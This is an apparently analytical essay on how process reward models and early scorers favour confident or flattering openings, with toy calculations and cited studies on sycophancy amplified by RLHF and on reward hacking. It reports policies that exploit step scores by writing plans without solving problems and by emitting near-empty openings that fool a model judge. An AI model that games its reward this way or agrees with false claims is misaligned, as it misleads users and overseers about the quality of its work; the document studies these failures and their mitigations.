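A scorer's bias toward confident or flattering openings can affect the finished answers when a system uses its scores to choose which unfinished answers to keep. The size of the effect depends on what else the early score measures. A small model gives a rough idea of the amounts.

### A model of early selection

Split an answer's final quality into the quality of its opening and the quality of everything after it, and let the early score see only the opening:

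final quality = opening + later

early score = opening + ½ · style + noise

Style stands for anything the scorer likes that doesn't make the answer better, such as a confident tone. Noise is random scoring error. All four terms are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The early score then correlates at 0.47 with final quality, close to the lower correlations between partial and final scores in the work on early rejection.

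Suppose the system keeps the top tenth of openings by early score. The average of each term then rises in proportion to the term's covariance with that score. Each of the last two columns changes one assumption.

| Average change among kept answers | All independent | Style and later quality correlate at −0.3 | Opening and later quality correlate at +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening quality | +1.17 | +1.17 | +1.17 |
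| Style | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Later quality | 0 | −0.18 | +0.35 |
| Final quality | +1.17 | +0.99 | +1.52 |

Selecting on early scores improves the answers in every column, even where style is correlated with worse endings. But selecting the top tenth by true final quality would have gained 2.48 in the first column, about twice as much. The early scores also exaggerate the gain, rising by 2.63 on average. Less than half of that rise comes from better openings. Most of the rest comes from selecting answers whose scores were high by chance, the same effect that misleads step-by-step search.

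The weight of ½ on style is an assumption, though a weight of zero would be hard to defend. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes this partly to training data with far more correct steps than incorrect ones, which teaches the models to reward fluency.

### Good answers that lose

Averages don't show what happens to individual answers. The four answers below each have a final quality of 2, in the top 8% of all answers.

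| Answer | Opening | Style | Later | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, assured opening | 2 | +2 | 0 | 86% |
| Strong, plain opening | 2 | 0 | 0 | 53% |
| Strong opening that states a doubt | 2 | −2 | 0 | 18% |
| Ordinary opening, strong ending | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3% |

Outputs that start slowly do worst because their merit hasn't appeared yet, even when the scoring is unbiased. Examples include a proof that begins by working through small cases and advice that gives the background before the recommendation.

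*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this loss. A problem has an easy branch and a hard one, and only the hard one leads to the solution, but the step scorer rates easy steps higher. A search that keeps the best-scoring step therefore fails whenever an easy step is among the candidates. Generating more candidates makes failure more likely. If each has at least a one-in-four chance of being easy, the chance of failure with 17 candidates is at least 99%.

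When an answer opens with a question, the value of that question depends on what the user says next, which neither the scorer nor a rollout by the model alone can supply. For example, when someone asks how much tax they owe, the best response begins by asking which country they live in. None of the experiments covered so far measured how early scorers treat such questions. For openings that state a doubt, the evidence is the measured preference for plain over hedged wording.

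### Answers that make a mistake and correct it

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how PRMs treat self-correction. They gave three PRMs two sets of mathematical solutions, all with the right final answer. One set had only correct steps, while each solution in the other included a mistake that was later corrected. The table shows how often each PRM judged the solutions correct.

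| PRM | Error-free solutions | Self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The two sets contain different solutions, so part of the gap may reflect harder problems. Qwen's apparent tolerance of mistakes may also come partly from failing to detect them. In a separate test of single steps, it accepted 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it accepted were correct. Skywork was too strict and accepted only 35% of correct steps.

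These PRMs were given the whole solution, including the correction. A scorer that judges the solution after the mistake but before the correction has even less evidence for keeping it.

The right score for a prefix that contains an error depends on what the score is for. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model reread each step together with what follows, and labels the step incorrect if later text had to repair it, even when the final answer is right. This labeling is sensible for finding errors but not for choosing which prefix to continue, because a prefix with an error that the policy usually repairs can be more likely to lead to a correct answer than an error-free one.

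Many PRMs rule out recovery from errors by design. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents a model whose score drops at the first error and stays low for the incorrect steps that follow. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues use labels that stop at the first error because they consider the correctness of later steps ambiguous. The main method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* assumes reasoning without backtracking, though the paper's appendix notes that a later step may correct an earlier mistake.

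The way a system combines step scores also affects which solution it selects. Suppose a steady solution scores 0.7 on all four steps, and one that slips and recovers scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.95. The steady solution ranks first if the system uses the lowest score (0.7 to 0.2), but second if it uses the last score (0.7 to 0.95). Cinquin and colleagues found that the lowest score tracked correctness best overall, followed by the last score, although the best choice varied between datasets. Penalizing a bad step is therefore often justified, probably because the model they tested seldom recovered from one.

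Recovery is common in some other systems. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal states instead of words, on multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases the model settled on one answer and then switched to another, and those cases had 34% higher accuracy than the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar to the question's wording, so a judge who stopped the model at its first choice in these cases would usually have scored that option.

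Yang and colleagues' remedy is to label a step after a mistake as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the mistake. A PRM trained on these labels picked a correct answer from 64 finished solutions on 81.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. Its lead shrank to one percentage point, or five problems, when it chose among eight candidates at every step. This may be because a step-by-step search often has to choose before the corrections appear.

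### Picking answers and changing the policy

The selection described so far limits the damage a scorer can do, because it only picks among answers that the policy already writes. If a strange opening appears in one answer in a million, best-of-100 can return it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average, however highly it scores. Training has no such limit, because it changes how often the policy writes the opening.

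Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which features training amplifies. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false claim.) They assume ideal training that maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. It multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ·r) and rescales, where r is the reward and λ sets the strength of training. For any feature g of an answer, the average then changes by

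Cov( g, exp(λ·r) ) / E[ exp(λ·r) ]

with both terms computed over the base policy's answers. A feature becomes more common if it goes with high exponentiated reward, and less common if it goes with low.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false claim in 40% of its answers, agreeing answers score 1, correcting answers score 0, and λ is 1. Training then raises agreement to 64%. When training is weak, the change in agreement is roughly λ times the covariance between agreement and reward, so whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which group of answers scores higher on average.

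Strong training can turn a fall in agreement into a rise. In one example, correcting answers always score 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and 5% score 6, for an average of only 0.3. At λ = 0.2, agreement falls slightly, to 38%, but at λ = 1 the rare 6s outweigh the many 0s and agreement rises to 84%.

Best-of-N changes the average value of a feature g by N · Cov( g, U^(N−1) ), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, only features of the very highest-scoring answers matter.

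Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N returned more sycophantic answers on those prompts and fewer on the others, as the theory predicts.

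All of this concerns complete answers. The algebra would also hold if r scored only the opening and g were a feature of the finished text. In the selection model above, it gives the same two-to-one ratio of opening quality to style. But the experiments didn't include early scores, so they don't show how strongly real early scores favour agreement.

The formula also shows why training is riskier than selection. If the one-in-a-million opening's reward is 20/λ higher than any other opening's, 99.8% of the trained policy's answers will start with it.

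### What policies learned from step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists PRMs among the developers' unsuccessful attempts while building a reasoning model. The developers write that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task. They also found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct. They still consider PRMs good at reranking finished answers and helpful in guided search, which fits the difference between using scores to pick outputs and using them to train a model. The paper gives no figures for these attempts.

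DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics and code with a reward for correct final answers and a required format, ignoring the quality of the reasoning in between. A reward based only on the finished output doesn't penalize mistakes the model corrects along the way. During training, accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model increasingly checked and revised its own work.

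*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how step scores can reward a good beginning with nothing after it. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow. Suppose three planning steps score 0.8 each and six solution steps, some of them wrong, score −0.2 each. The whole answer totals 1.2, but the plan alone totals 2.4. In the paper's experiments, policies trained on sums learned to write the thinking steps and never solve the problem.

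They replaced the sum with the lowest score from that step onwards, so a plan loses its credit if the solution later goes wrong. Training became far more stable and matched the results of training on checked answers in about 30% as many steps. In the example, though, a plan that stops without an answer still has a minimum of 0.8, against −0.2 for the full attempt, so a separate check is needed to catch the missing answer. Adding a small share of rewards based on checked final answers, about 10%, reduced the hacking further and produced their best model.

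Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a policy trained against a model judge collapsed into producing near-empty openings, which the judge accepted as correct answers. To fix this, they cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to the first sentence, labeled them all as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. Judges trained on this data almost never accepted such openings and agreed with people on ordinary answers about as well as before.

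Later work suggests that "inevitably" overstates how bad the problem must be. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without human labels, using a language model's probabilities for where the first error lies. Policies still exploited it, but less often and less severely than they exploited a PRM trained on human labels. One small model trained with it ended up four points more accurate than when it was trained with a reward for correct final answers.

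Partial credit can also be designed so that finishing always earns the most. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) break a reference solution into intermediate results and reward the policy for each one it reaches. With four intermediate results and a final answer, a plain count would give 4 to an attempt that reaches all four and then fails, but only 2 to one that reaches the answer by a shortcut through a single intermediate result. They therefore count every result as reached once the policy reaches the answer, which gives the shortcut 5. Wrong turns don't reduce the reward, because the count never goes down.

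One reward counts how many of a reference solution's results an output reaches. If some policy can reach the answer every time, the best policies under this reward are provably also the best under a reward for final answers alone. For a weaker policy, the reward may still favor unfinished work. On a problem with five results, an approach that reliably reaches four earns more than one that solves the problem 30% of the time and otherwise gets nowhere, which averages 1.5. The method also needs a reference solution, which essays and advice rarely have.

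Early scores can also shape a policy through its training data. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) had different PRMs each choose 1,000 of 59,000 reasoning traces, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 67.8% to 77.0%, depending on the PRM. It was 68.4% with randomly chosen traces and 78.8% with examples chosen by people. Zou and colleagues attribute the PRMs' shortfall to the branching and revision in such traces, which PRMs trained on tidy solutions have rarely seen. When the best PRM scored the tidy final response instead of the trace, the model's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.8%. This closes nearly half the gap to the human-chosen examples, but amounts to only four problems.

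### When a strong opening deserves its score

Preferring good openings makes sense when they lead to good endings, as in the last column of the first table. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step of a reasoning trace has a disproportionate influence on the final answer in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. Using a reward model to discard weak first steps cut computation by up to 70% with no loss of accuracy.

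Openings also matter in themselves because some people act on them without reading further, as in the earlier example of the two medicines. If half of all readers stop after the opening, the later part counts half as much on average, and the early score's correlation with the value readers get rises from 0.47 to 0.60. Part of the advantage that early scoring gives a front-loaded answer is then justified.

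This defence applies to a clear recommendation in the first line, but not to a compliment or a confident tone, because readers who stop early can't act on those. It also doesn't apply to hidden reasoning, which has no readers.

Researchers could separate merit from bias by writing two versions of the same answer, one with the main point first and one with it last. Some readers would get the whole text and others only the opening, and all of them would then make the decision the answer was meant to help with. Suppose putting the point first is worth 2 points on a ten-point scale to readers who stop early and nothing to the rest. If usage data show that 30% of readers stop early, the version with the point first should score 0.6 points higher. If the scorer rates it 1.5 points higher, the other 0.9 is bias.

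For reasoning, where only the final answer counts, the basic test for early-score bias is enough as long as it includes a random sample of the prefixes the system would normally discard. If prefixes that state a doubt or contain a slip lead to correct answers more often than others with the same early score, the scorer is underrating them. Repeating the test during training would show whether rising early scores still come with more correct answers.
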